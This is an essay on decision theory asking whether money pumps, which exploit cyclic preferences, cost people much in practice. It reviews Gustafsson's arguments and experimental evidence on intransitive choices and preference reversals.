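# Do rare money pumps make cyclic preferences costly in practice?

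## What is a money pump, and what does it need in order to work?

A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how a rational person would choose, where it is used to argue that preferences should not be cyclic. Someone has cyclic preferences if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. According to the money-pump argument, they would swap A for C, C for B and B for A, paying a little along the way, and end up with what they started with and less money. Clear cases of this seem to be rare outside thought experiments, which raises the question of whether cyclic preferences cost anything in practice.

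The basic relation is ranking one option at least as high as another. A person who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as X, is indifferent between them. A person who ranks X at least as high as Y, but not Y at least as high as X, strictly prefers X. Transitivity requires anyone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, to rank X at least as high as Z. A strict cycle is a loop in which every link is a strict preference. The rule against strict cycles is weaker than transitivity, which also excludes some loops that contain indifference. Both are coherence requirements, which are rules on how preferences must fit together, whatever they are preferences for.

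Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds the assumption that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y would give up at least some small amount to have X rather than Y. The exploiter, the person who designs the offers and collects the payments, relies on these amounts for profit.

### The dean and the three contracts

In Gustafsson's main illustration, set in 1955, a dean has offered a new recruit contract A, a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The other possible contracts are B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers A to B because the higher rank is worth more to him than $500, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. The dean hints that he could offer C instead of A, and the recruit pays him $20 to make the swap. For another $20 the dean replaces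 C with B, and for a third $20 he replaces B with A. The recruit now has contract A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean is hinting at C again.

The story goes back to *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), who credited Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation with the inspiration. Their version ends while the victim, a Mr. S., is hearing his third offer. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" in a paper ten years later.

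After the first trade the recruit holds C, has spent $20, and is better off by his own preferences. After the second he holds B and has spent $40. He prefers B to C, but he prefers A to B and had A before he spent anything, so whether he has lost depends on whether we compare his position with the one after the first trade or the one he started in. After the third trade he has clearly lost, because he holds A again and has less money than when he started.

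His reasoning about each pair is understandable. He goes by rank when the salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart, and many people compare jobs or flats in roughly this way. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes several other ways that preferences can become cyclic. In one, a person compares a hundred options in a hundred respects and prefers the option in each pair that is better in more respects. Each option after the first can beat the one before it in ninety-nine respects, while the first beats the last in ninety-nine.

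### What the dean has going for him

The dean knows the recruit's preferences and can grant all three contracts, nobody interrupts, and the recruit never refuses an offer. A real exploiter would have to arrange all of these conditions.

First, the cycle has to last as long as the trading does. Davidson and colleagues noted that choices happen one after another, and each may come from a ranking that was orderly at that moment. They therefore prefer to treat preferences as dispositions that a person has over a period of time, and particular choices only as evidence of them. If Mr. S. changed his mind about the full and the assistant professorship after his first two choices, his choices are no longer evidence of a cycle. He may still have paid the department head, but he bought something he had come to want, and nobody can count on him to pay for another round.

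Each payment must also leave standing the preference that it exploits. Rabinowicz writes this condition as a chain, which at the dean's prices comes to

A − $60 ≻ B − $40 ≻ C − $20 ≻ A

where X ≻ Y means that the recruit strictly prefers X to Y, and "A − $60" is contract A with $60 gone. Read from right to left, the chain follows the trades. Because the payments add up, it is not enough that he prefers A to B with a full wallet. He must still do so after paying $40. On a salary of $5,000 that is a fairly safe bet for one round. Someone who has paid out several hundred dollars might begin to find the better-paid posts more attractive, and then the cycle breaks.

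The exploiter need not charge for every swap. In the version Gustafsson treats as standard, the first two swaps are free and the person pays only for the last. The person must still strictly prefer what they get in each free swap, or they have no reason to make it.

A cycle might be too weak to pump. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a short forum post, imagines someone whose three preferences are each too weak to justify even the smallest payment that exists. One could try charging a dollar with some tiny probability instead, but there is a limit to how small a probability anyone can physically produce. The post concedes that such a person is almost impossible to tell apart from someone indifferent between the three options. A cycle that weak would cost its owner almost nothing anyway.

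The exploiter also has to know the victim's preferences, because offers work in only one direction round the loop. Had the dean offered to swap A for B, the recruit would have refused, since he prefers A. In Gustafsson's example, the dean simply hears about the recruit's preferences from "a little birdie". He also limits every choice to two contracts. Shown all the possible end results together, a person with cyclic preferences might settle on one of them or might be at a loss, but, as Rabinowicz remarks, would presumably never pick A minus $60 while plain A was on the list. (Being at a loss was Davidson and colleagues' main objection to Mr. S.'s preferences: whichever job he takes, he prefers another.) An exploiter who cannot keep the other options out of sight, or who has to wait while a rival makes offers in a different order, is in a much weaker position.

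A money pump needs goods that can change hands and come back, such as contracts in a dean's drawer. It can't use a cup of coffee someone has already drunk or a career they have already had. People also have many preferences about things no exploiter could deliver, such as how many people should live in the future. Gustafsson acknowledges that his argument assumes the sequence of offers is possible, and he calls this assumption substantial.

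Each swap also involves time, fees and trouble. Suppose that at some step the person would pay at most *m* for the exchange itself, and that these burdens, measured in money, come to *v* for the person and *e* for the exploiter. The exploiter can charge at most *m* − *v*, and profits only if the charges over the whole loop exceed the sum of the *e*'s. The *m*'s around the loop must therefore add up to more than all the *v*'s and *e*'s combined. If drawing up a contract took more than $20 of the dean's time, exploiting the recruit would not be worth his while.

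A money pump also needs its target to keep accepting offers. He does so if he judges each offer as if it were the last, which decision theorists call myopic choice. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees what is coming may refuse, though Rabinowicz and Gustafsson have since described pumps that work even on people who look ahead. People also refuse for ordinary reasons, such as getting bored or growing suspicious when asked for money a second time.

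### Three cups of coffee

Everything so far assumes strict preference at every link, and many failures of transitivity are not like that. Gustafsson takes from Luce (1956) the case of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If taste is all he cares about, he is indifferent between one lump and two, indifferent between two and three, and strictly prefers three to one. Transitivity fails, yet there is no strict cycle. (There would be one if he also wanted to cut down on sugar whenever he could not taste the difference. He would then prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.)

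An exploiter can charge the drinker who cares only about taste for moving from one lump to three. The difficulty is getting him back, because he has no reason to move from three to two or from two to one. Davidson and colleagues thought he would make both moves, because a man who believes neighbouring options are equal in value will accept each swap and so end up with a worse option than he started with. He might, but he has no more reason to swap than to stay put, and even the slight nuisance of getting up from the table would be enough to stop him.

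The usual repair is to attach small costs to the options, so that indifference tips over into strict preference. To put invented figures on it, let the drinker be willing to pay up to 10 cents to have three lumps rather than one, and let him compare

- one lump, free
- two lumps, for 3 cents
- three lumps, for 6 cents.

The drinker prefers three lumps for 6 cents to one lump for free, since the better taste is worth 10 cents to him. He prefers two lumps for 3 cents to three lumps for 6 cents, since they taste the same and he saves 3 cents. By the same reasoning, he prefers one lump for free to two lumps for 3 cents. These strict preferences form a cycle that an exploiter can use to take his money. If each swap carries a 1-cent fee, he pays 7 cents to get three lumps, gets 2 cents back when he moves to two lumps and another 2 cents when he returns to one. He ends up with the cup he started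 with and 3 cents less. Higher fees could take more, but never more than 10 cents per round, the value he places on the better taste.

Critics object to the step where a saving of 3 cents breaks the tie. This step relies on the principle that if someone is indifferent between X and Y, and prefers Y to Y at a small cost, then they must prefer X to Y at a small cost. But this principle is a special case of transitivity, so someone who doubts transitivity need not accept it. Gustafsson takes a stock counterexample from Restle (1961). It seems reasonable to be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and to stay indifferent when the Boston trip costs $1, while preferring the free Boston trip to the one that costs $1. Gustafsson concedes that using the tie-breaking principle against such cases assumes the point at issue.

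He does not give up the conclusion, however. Indifference that ignores small costs, he argues, behaves just like an inability to compare two options, and he has a separate pump for people who cannot compare. He also offers a way to build the strict cycle without the tie-breaking principle, using gambles. Applied to the coffee drinker, it needs three events of which exactly one will happen:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
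|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

In event 1, the drinker prefers the cup he gets from gamble 1 to the one he gets from gamble 2, and in the other two events he likes the cups equally well. Gamble 2 is likewise better than gamble 3 in event 3 and equally good otherwise, and gamble 3 is better than gamble 1 in event 2 and equally good otherwise. So if he prefers any gamble that is better in one event and no worse in the others, his preferences form a strict cycle, with gamble 1 preferred to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

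Mongin (2018) objects that nobody can dictate the drinker's beliefs. An exploiter may announce that a roulette wheel will settle which event occurs, but the drinker may disbelieve him and consider one of the events impossible, in which case the strict cycle need not arise. This seems to complicate the exploiter's task more than it refutes the argument, since he can look for three events that the drinker considers possible. But he would then have to know the drinker's beliefs as well as his tastes.

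### Exposure

In practice, the cost of having cyclic preferences depends on exposure, or expected loss, which is how often a pump arises multiplied by how much money it takes. If one dean in a thousand behaved like the dean in Gustafsson's example, and the recruit dealt with only one dean in his life, his exposure would be $60 divided by 1,000, or 6 cents.

A money pump needs all of its conditions at once, so it cannot occur more often than the rarest of them. The loss depends on the margins and the number of rounds, and it varies widely. Rabinowicz analyses pumps that stop after a fixed number of rounds, but he also mentions indefinite ones that run until the victim is ruined. Losing 3 cents every week costs $1.56 a year, while a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing the professor's whole $5,000 salary has an expected cost of $5 a year. Rare pumps can therefore cost more than frequent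 ones, so their rarity alone does not settle how much cyclic preferences cost.

A good estimate of the cost would not settle whether the rule against cyclic preferences is correct either. Rabinowicz splits the traditional view into two claims: that an exploiter can pump people with cyclic preferences, and that this makes the preferences irrational. He accepts the first, even for people who look ahead, but doubts the second, because a preference may have good grounds as well as bad consequences. On his view, the rule would need some other defence even if people were often exposed to pumps. Gustafsson thinks that being exploitable does prove the preferences irrational, and that this holds even if nobody ever meets a pump.

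## How often do people have strictly cyclic preferences?

A money pump requires someone with strictly cyclic preferences, so exposure to money pumps depends first on how many such people there are. Psychologists and economists have looked for them since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between two options at a time. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A has made cyclic choices. In experiments with gambles, this happens in roughly 15% to 30% of cases. It is much less clear how many of these people really have cyclic preferences. Some researchers think almost none do, while others have designed gambles on which they argue a large minority do.

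### How orderly people give cyclic answers

Three choices with two possible answers each allow eight sets of answers. Six fit a ranking, and the other two are the loop above and its reverse, so someone who tossed a coin for every answer would give a cyclic set a quarter of the time. The main experiments forced participants to choose, which meant that those who were indifferent between all three options could not say so. If they picked at random, about a quarter of them would have looked cyclic.

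People who do have a ranking make mistakes. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but, on each choice, picks the wrong option with probability *e*, independently of the other choices. They give the loop A over B, B over C, C over A if they get only the last pair wrong, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*)². They give the reverse loop if they get the first two pairs wrong and the last one right, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*). Together that makes

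*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*)

or 9% at *e* = 0.1 and 16% at *e* = 0.2. Mistakes alone can't push the figure above 25%, provided that people confuse the best option with the worst no more often than they confuse either with the one in between.

Asking the same three questions twice helps a great deal, because an orderly person then has to make matching mistakes both times:

| Chance of a mistake on each choice | Person with a ranking: gives a loop when asked once | Person with a ranking: gives the same loop twice | Person with a strict cycle: gives the same loop twice |
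|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.2% | 74% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.7% | 53% |
| 20% | 16% | 1.7% | 26% |
| 50% | 25% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The second round of questions also shows how often people make mistakes. Someone with error rate *e* answers a repeated question differently with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), exactly twice the chance that their mistakes produce a cycle. So if participants switch on 20% of repeated choices, mistakes alone should make about 10% of their sets cyclic.

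A loop can also appear when we combine several rankings, even if none of them contains a loop. If one person ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, a second B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and it may be all that one of the oldest experiments on cyclic preferences found. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported choices between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and argued that utility theory fails to reflect people's preferences in many economic situations. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, describe his evidence as a loop in the pooled answers of all participants. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*,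 list him among researchers who counted the loops of individual respondents. But Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looking back on a dozen years of such experiments, wrote that neither May nor anyone else had found a significant violation of transitivity. More recently, *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) traces a pattern in the pooled snack choices of 31 people to something like Condorcet's paradox, with each person choosing the snack they prefer 87% of the time.

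The same thing can happen inside one person. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places, 30 times for each pair. She picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. He begins to doubt her rationality. But she always picks the place nearer to where she teaches that day, and she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. Her ranking on any one day has no cycle. An exploiter might sell her a swap on each day, but only because her ranking had changed in between, as Mr. S.'s may have.

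### The early experiments with gambles

Tversky wanted to know whether he could reliably produce cyclic preferences, and did not try to estimate how common they are. His gamble *a* paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less, with a probability 1/24 higher, ending with gamble *e*, which paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to reason much as the dean's recruit did, choosing the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between *a* and *e*.

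He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who chose the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred *e* to *a*. (Someone choosing at random would have a 5 in 32 chance of passing this screen, and someone with the transitive ranking *e*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* would also pass.) These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose from every pair 20 times. The first participant chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but also chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and for five the violation of transitivity was statistically significant. One participant explained that he took the higher payoff when gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he said he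 didn't think so but wasn't sure.

If none of the ten students Tversky sent away had cyclic preferences, then 5 of the original 18 did. But according to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the choices in 1985 and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one participant.

Small changes to the gambles also made a large difference. Tversky gave his screening test to 36 other students, about 6 of whom would have passed by choosing at random. With the original gambles 13 passed, compared with 6 when he doubled the steps in probability and 8 when he cut the steps between the prizes from 25 cents to 10. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of his main task by other researchers and report that many participants' majority choices formed loops of the kind he predicted.

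Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, did not screen anyone. They wanted to know whether cyclic preferences lie behind preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. They gave 200 people five sets of three gambles each. One set consisted of

- a 30% chance of £18
- a 60% chance of £8
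- £4 for certain.

The researchers used regret theory to predict loops in one direction. In this theory, people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option, and give disproportionate weight to large differences. Such a person might choose £4 over a 60% chance of £8, and a 60% chance of £8 over a 30% chance of £18, but choose the 30% chance of £18 over £4 because £18 is so much more than £4. Participants could look through all the questions first and revise earlier answers, and they played one choice for real money.

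In each of the ten sets, between 14% and 29% of answers were cyclic, and the overall rate was 20%. Ninety-eight people gave cyclic answers only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction, 11 in both and 72 in neither. Loomes and colleagues took this imbalance as strong evidence against random error as the explanation, because they expected random error to produce both directions equally often.

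That expectation holds for people who answer by tossing a coin, but not for everyone who makes mistakes. In the set above, the answers of 42 out of 100 people ranked the £4 first, the chance of £8 second and the chance of £18 last. A single mistake, in the choice between the first and the last, turns these answers into the predicted loop, while the opposite loop takes two mistakes. At an error rate of 10%, the predicted loop is therefore nine times as likely for these people. We should expect mistakes to cause some of the imbalance, though perhaps not all of it. Sopher and Gigliotti repeated the experiment in 1993 and could explain their results by non-cyclic preferences plus error, but Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this required error rates that sometimes exceeded 25%. Starmer and Sugden found the same imbalance in another replication in 1998. Loomes and colleagues asked each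 question only once, so we can't tell how many of their 128 cyclic participants would have repeated their loop.

### What should count as a real cycle?

The dispute over these experiments is mostly about how to infer a preference from variable choices. Tversky said that a person prefers X to Y if they choose X more than half the time, so they have a real cycle if their majority choices form a loop. The corresponding rule, *weak stochastic transitivity*, requires someone who chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, to choose X over Z at least half the time. The rule works well for people who have one fixed ranking and sometimes make mistakes. But it would count the adviser with three classrooms as having cyclic preferences, even though the adviser has an orderly ranking every day.

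Regenwetter and colleagues therefore treat a person as a mixture of rankings, one of which is in force at each choice. No single ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A. It can satisfy two of the three at most, so however often the person moves from one ranking to another,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

This is a form of the *triangle inequality*. The adviser's rates add up to exactly 2. A second adviser in the same example picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time, which adds up to 2.1. No pattern of moving between classrooms could explain that, even though his majority choices rank A over B over C. Regenwetter and colleagues count a cycle as real only if it violates this inequality by more than chance could explain. They reanalyzed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found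 violations around 5% of the time, about as often as their test would raise false alarms. They concluded that preferences seem to be generally transitive.

The result for Tversky's first participant depends heavily on the choice of test. He chose *a* over *c* 70% of the time, *c* over *e* 60% and *e* over *a* 85%. Each rate is a majority, so weak stochastic transitivity fails. The rates also add up to 2.15, which is over the limit of 2, but with 20 choices per pair the excess is smaller than one standard error. He might have a strict cycle or just change his mind a lot.

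The triangle inequality also has a weakness, because people with cyclic preferences can satisfy it. Someone with a strict cycle who made a mistake on a third of their choices would pick each option over the next one in the loop two thirds of the time, just like the adviser. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, argues that neither test properly compares orderly preferences with cyclic ones when people may have several patterns of preference and also make mistakes.

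His alternative is to ask each question more than once. His model allows each person any pattern of true preferences, including a cyclic one, and each choice its own error rate, which he estimates from how often people switch when the choice is repeated. A cycle counts as real if people repeat it more often than their errors can explain. *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2009) applied this method to gambles for which two theories predicted cycles. Few people repeated a cycle, and the data were compatible with everyone being transitive. Another study of this kind, *Dominance and transitivity*, found about 3% violations after correcting for error, and added that a sceptic might consider this too few to build a theory on.

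### Gambles built to produce cycles

These rates may be low because experimenters used the wrong gambles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based their design on a mathematical paradox in which, of three random quantities, the first can be likely to exceed the second, the second the third, and the third the first. They adapted this into ten sets of three gambles and added an eleventh set, similar to the gambles in earlier work on preference reversals, as a control. One hundred students at the University of Warwick answered every question twice, with other tasks in between, and played one of their choices for real money.

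On average 26.5% of the answers to the ten designed sets were cyclic, against 6% in the control set. The most productive set was

- X: a two-thirds chance of £15, otherwise £3
- Y: £10 for certain
- Z: a one-third chance of £27, otherwise £5.

Here 119 of 200 answers were cyclic. Most often people chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. This set had already been identified in an earlier pilot, in which 19 of 27 people gave cyclic answers. When Butler and Pogrebna made a similar set in which X had the higher minimum prize and Z the lower, the number of cyclic answers fell to 42 of 200.

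All 100 students gave at least one cyclic answer, but mistakes alone could produce nearly the same result. The students switched on 32% of repeated choices, so if they made mistakes at a uniform rate, about 16% of their answers would be cyclic even if their preferences weren't. With 20 chances each, about 97 of 100 people without cyclic preferences would then give at least one cyclic answer.

The repeated answers are harder to explain away. In 1,000 cases, a student answered the same designed set twice, and in 366 of them the student gave the same three answers both times. Of these 366, 117 were loops. If every student had an orderly ranking and was equally likely to make a mistake on any pair, we would expect at most 31 repeated loops, and that many only if they chose every answer at random. If every student changed rankings as much as the adviser, drawing a new one at random for each choice,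 we would expect about 89. The more consistent half of the students also gave more loops than the less consistent half, an average of 6.2 out of 20 compared with 4.6, which is further evidence against noise.

Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three gambles at once. If each choice comes from an orderly ranking, anyone who puts Y first must also prefer Y to Z, so Y can't come first more often than it beats Z. In the set above, Y beat Z in 35.5% of paired choices but came first in 48.5% of the rankings. Random switching between orderly rankings can't produce this unless seeing three gambles together changes how often people use each ranking. In that case, their preferences depend on what else is on offer, which is a different failure from cyclic preferences.

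Birnbaum then applied his own method to these choices. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, he still found significant violations of transitivity, but they didn't fit the paradox the gambles came from. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the results generally supported the original evidence, and that he and Pogrebna had not committed to a direction. Both sides seem to agree that at least some of these cycles are real, and disagree mainly about why people have them.

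### Do people hesitate when they go round the loop?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to separate preference from error by looking at how long people take to choose. When two options are close in value, people decide more slowly and make more mistakes. So if cycles came from mistakes, at least one choice in each cycle should tend to be slow.

Their formal test checks whether, among the choices a person made before each possible deadline, they chose X over Y more often than Y over X. If this holds for every deadline, they conclude that the person really prefers X. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed, as long as they average out to zero and people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If it fails for any deadline, they draw no conclusion about that pair. They count a cycle as real only if every preference in it passes the test.

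Two of the participants show the difference. All the gambles in their experiment paid a sum in experimental dollars or nothing. Participant 26 chose

- $500 at 29% over $475 at 32%, 55% of the time
- $475 at 32% over $450 at 35%, 80% of the time
- $450 at 35% over $500 at 29%, 60% of the time.

The last link failed the test, so this loop may come from noise. Participant 27 chose

- $400 at 41% over $425 at 38%, 65% of the time
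- $425 at 38% over $450 at 35%, 90% of the time
- $450 at 35% over $400 at 41%, 60% of the time.

All three links passed. (The triangle inequality happens to divide them the same way, with sums of 1.95 and 2.15.)

The choices came from two older experiments. In one, 60 people chose from 20 pairs of gambles 48 times each. In the other, 30 people chose from ten pairs 20 times each while in a brain scanner. By the test of weak stochastic transitivity, 20.8% of possible loops were cyclic in the first experiment and 15.4% in the second. The rates were only slightly lower, at 19.2% and 13.8%, among loops in which every link passed the response-time test. Individual rates ranged from about 2% to 40% in the first experiment and from 0% to 50% in the second.

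The 19% and 14% figures are shares of possible loops, not of people. The method could test only about 21% of the loops in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Multiplying the averages gives confirmed cycles in roughly 4% of all possible loops in the first experiment and 6% to 8% in the second. The remaining majority-choice loops may or may not be real.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider the debate settled, which seems a little strong because their conclusion depends on faster choices reflecting stronger preferences. If people can read the size of a prize faster than they can judge a probability, choices based on the prize will be quick even when the preference is weak. But anyone who attributes all the loops to noise now has to explain why so many of them involve fast choices. In the second experiment, 90% of the loops in majority choices consisted entirely of pairs on which the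 participant was faster than usual.

### What an exploiter would have to work with

An exploiter can best use people who give the same cycle each time he returns. On Butler and Pogrebna's designed gambles, between 5 and 26 of the 100 students gave the same cycle twice, depending on the set. Because mistakes also hide real cycles, Butler and Pogrebna prefer to count only cases where a student repeated all three answers. Of these, 32% were cyclic, compared with 1 of 52 in the control set. So a sizeable minority of people may have strictly cyclic preferences over gambles designed to produce them, but perhaps only a few in a hundred do over other gambles.

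There is less evidence on choices other than gambles. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 people chose between ways of dividing a budget into three parts, and 69 of them made no cyclic choices. One of the others chose a 25–50–25 split over 42–32–26, and 42–32–26 over 25–32–43, but 25–32–43 over 25–50–25. Many participants were inconsistent in another way, as only 26 kept the same order when the experimenters changed how far the options lay from the person's ideal budget. For purchases, *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) reports an average rate of 7.7% for violations due to transitivity.

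Real cycles seem to occur mainly when people must trade one feature against another and accept a series of small changes that they reject when they see them all at once. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that in the most common cycles, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance for a much bigger prize.

This evidence doesn't show that anyone would pay to go round the loop, because the experiments let people choose for free. Butler and Pogrebna asked their students to mark whether they preferred a gamble slightly or strongly, but did not report the answers. The response-time test shows the direction of a preference but not how much it is worth. A person's choices can also vary a good deal even when the test finds a cycle. If participant 27's choices at each step are independent, the chance that he accepts three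 free swaps in a row is 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 35%, and any charge would presumably lower it.

Tversky's gambles at least limit what most of the swaps in a cycle could cost. His first participant usually preferred *a*, which had a $5.00 prize, to *b*, which had a $4.75 prize. If he had paid 25 cents to swap *b* for *a*, winning would have left him with $4.75, the same as winning *b* but with a smaller chance, and losing would have left him 25 cents down. He could therefore sensibly have paid only less than 25 cents, and the same is true of each of the other three swaps between neighbours. A full round from *e* back to *e* would have cost him less than a dollar for those four swaps, plus whatever he would pay to exchange *a* for *e*.

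## What happens when experimenters try to pump people?

In a few experiments, people did have to pay. These experiments rely on preference reversals, where people's prices for gambles contradict their choices. An exploiter can use the stated prices to work out how much he can charge. But the prices also make the results harder to interpret, since people may reverse because they have strictly cyclic preferences or just because they are bad at pricing gambles.

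### A student and two gambles

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked people to choose between two gambles at a time and later to price each gamble separately. In every pair, one gamble (the *P bet*) had the higher probability of winning, and the other (the *$ bet*) had the bigger prize. People who chose the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet.

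A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how an exploiter could use this. After an experiment, Lichtenstein interviewed a student about two gambles:

- P bet: a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points, otherwise lose 100
- $ bet: an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points, otherwise lose 150.

The two are worth almost the same on average, 386 points for the P bet and 385 for the $ bet. The student had chosen the P bet all three times. He had priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the $ bet at 500, 650 and finally 550. Lichtenstein then talked him through three trades:

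1. He buys the $ bet from her for 550 points, his own price.
2. She offers him the P bet in exchange, and he accepts because he prefers it.
3. She buys the P bet from him for 401 points, one more than he said it was worth.

The student now has no gamble and is 149 points poorer. On every round, an exploiter who trades at the stated prices gains the price of the $ bet minus the price of the P bet. The student said "I'm losing money" after the second trade, and after the third he laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this.

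Experimenters usually ask for the lowest price at which someone would sell a gamble, but the pump's first trade requires that person to buy at that price, and people often demand more to sell something than they would pay for it. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reports that in the 1971 experiments with imaginary payoffs, people chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher in 42.5% of cases when they stated selling prices and 27.1% when they stated buying prices. With selling prices and real payoffs of between 80 cents and $8, the figure was 32.1%. The opposite reversal was much rarer, at 3% to 13%.

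Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding but confirmed it in 1979. When their participants chose the P bet, they put a higher price on the $ bet 56% of the time if they were paid a fixed $7, and 70% of the time if they played for real money.

### Cyclic preferences or bad prices?

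The student prefers the P bet to the $ bet, and his prices imply that he also prefers the $ bet to 500 points and 500 points to the P bet. Together, these preferences would make his reversal a strict cycle. But if he would take 500 points over the $ bet in a straight choice, there is no cycle in his choices, and he has just overpriced the $ bet.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990. For each pair of gambles they set a sum of money, X, and asked people to choose between X and each gamble. Suppose someone chose the P bet over the $ bet, but priced the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5, and X was $4. If they also choose the $ bet over $4, and $4 over the P bet, their choices form a loop. If they choose $4 over the $ bet, their price for the $ bet was higher than their choices support. Braga gives the results for the 620 reversals in which X fell between the two prices:

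| Choices involving X | Share of reversals | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet over X, X over P bet | 10.0% | choices are cyclic |
| X over both gambles | 65.5% | $ bet overpriced |
| Both gambles over X | 6.1% | P bet underpriced |
| P bet over X, X over $ bet | 18.4% | both |

So nine out of ten of these reversals came from prices that disagreed with choices. Some or all of the other tenth may not be real cycles. If people who preferred X to both gambles mistakenly chose the $ bet over X about 13% of the time, those mistakes alone would produce all the loops in the table. Mistakes can also hide real cycles, so the true share could be above 10%, but cyclic preferences seem unlikely to explain most reversals of this kind. Most of the payoffs were imaginary, though a group in which 15% of participants would be paid for real gave similar results.

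Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a gamble by starting from the prize and adjusting down too little, which inflates the price of a gamble with a large prize and a small chance of winning. The student's own explanation fits this. He said he priced the $ bet at 550 because he had about a one-third chance of winning and 550 was about a third. A third of the 1,600-point prize is 533, so he seems to have left out the 150 points he would probably lose.

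Similar disagreements appear when no gambles are involved. Braga describes a study in Israel by Tversky and two co-authors, who asked about two road-safety programmes. One would reduce yearly deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% took the more expensive programme. Other participants saw the programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Only 4% gave a figure implying they preferred the more expensive programme.

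Some evidence points the other way. In 1989 Loomes, Starmer and Sugden asked 93 people to price gambles and another 93 to make only choices. If the people who gave prices had chosen in line with them, they would have produced about 12 loops in the usual direction and 6 in the other. The people who made choices produced 14 and 4. So for these gambles, prices and choices implied similar numbers of loops. But the experimenters' display made it easy to compare what each option would pay in each event, and their P bets had a lower chance of winning than usual. Regret theory, which they were testing, also can't explain the student's price of 550. On that theory, anyone who prefers the P bet to the $ bet must also prefer a certain 400 points to the $ bet, since the P bet never pays more than 400.

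So most people who reverse lack one of the strict preferences that a money pump needs. Someone who prices the $ bet at $5 but would rather have $4 than the bet has no reason to buy it for $5. An experimenter can still take their money by making them trade at the price they stated. We learn from such experiments what happens when people have to trade on inconsistent answers, but rather little about the minority with strictly cyclic preferences.

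### Taking the money

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, took real money from their participants. As Braga describes it, people received an initial stake of $7, chose one gamble from each of six pairs and priced all twelve, then repeated both tasks in a second run. After each run, the experimenter put one group through the three trades once for every pair on which they had reversed. Someone who had priced the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5 lost $2 on that pair. Nobody had warned this group about the pump, but they knew that the experimenter could make any trade that fitted their answers. Another group did the same tasks without being pumped.

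| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, no pump | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Reversals per person, pump | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Average gap between the two prices, no pump | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Average gap between the two prices, pump | $3.27 | $1.77 |

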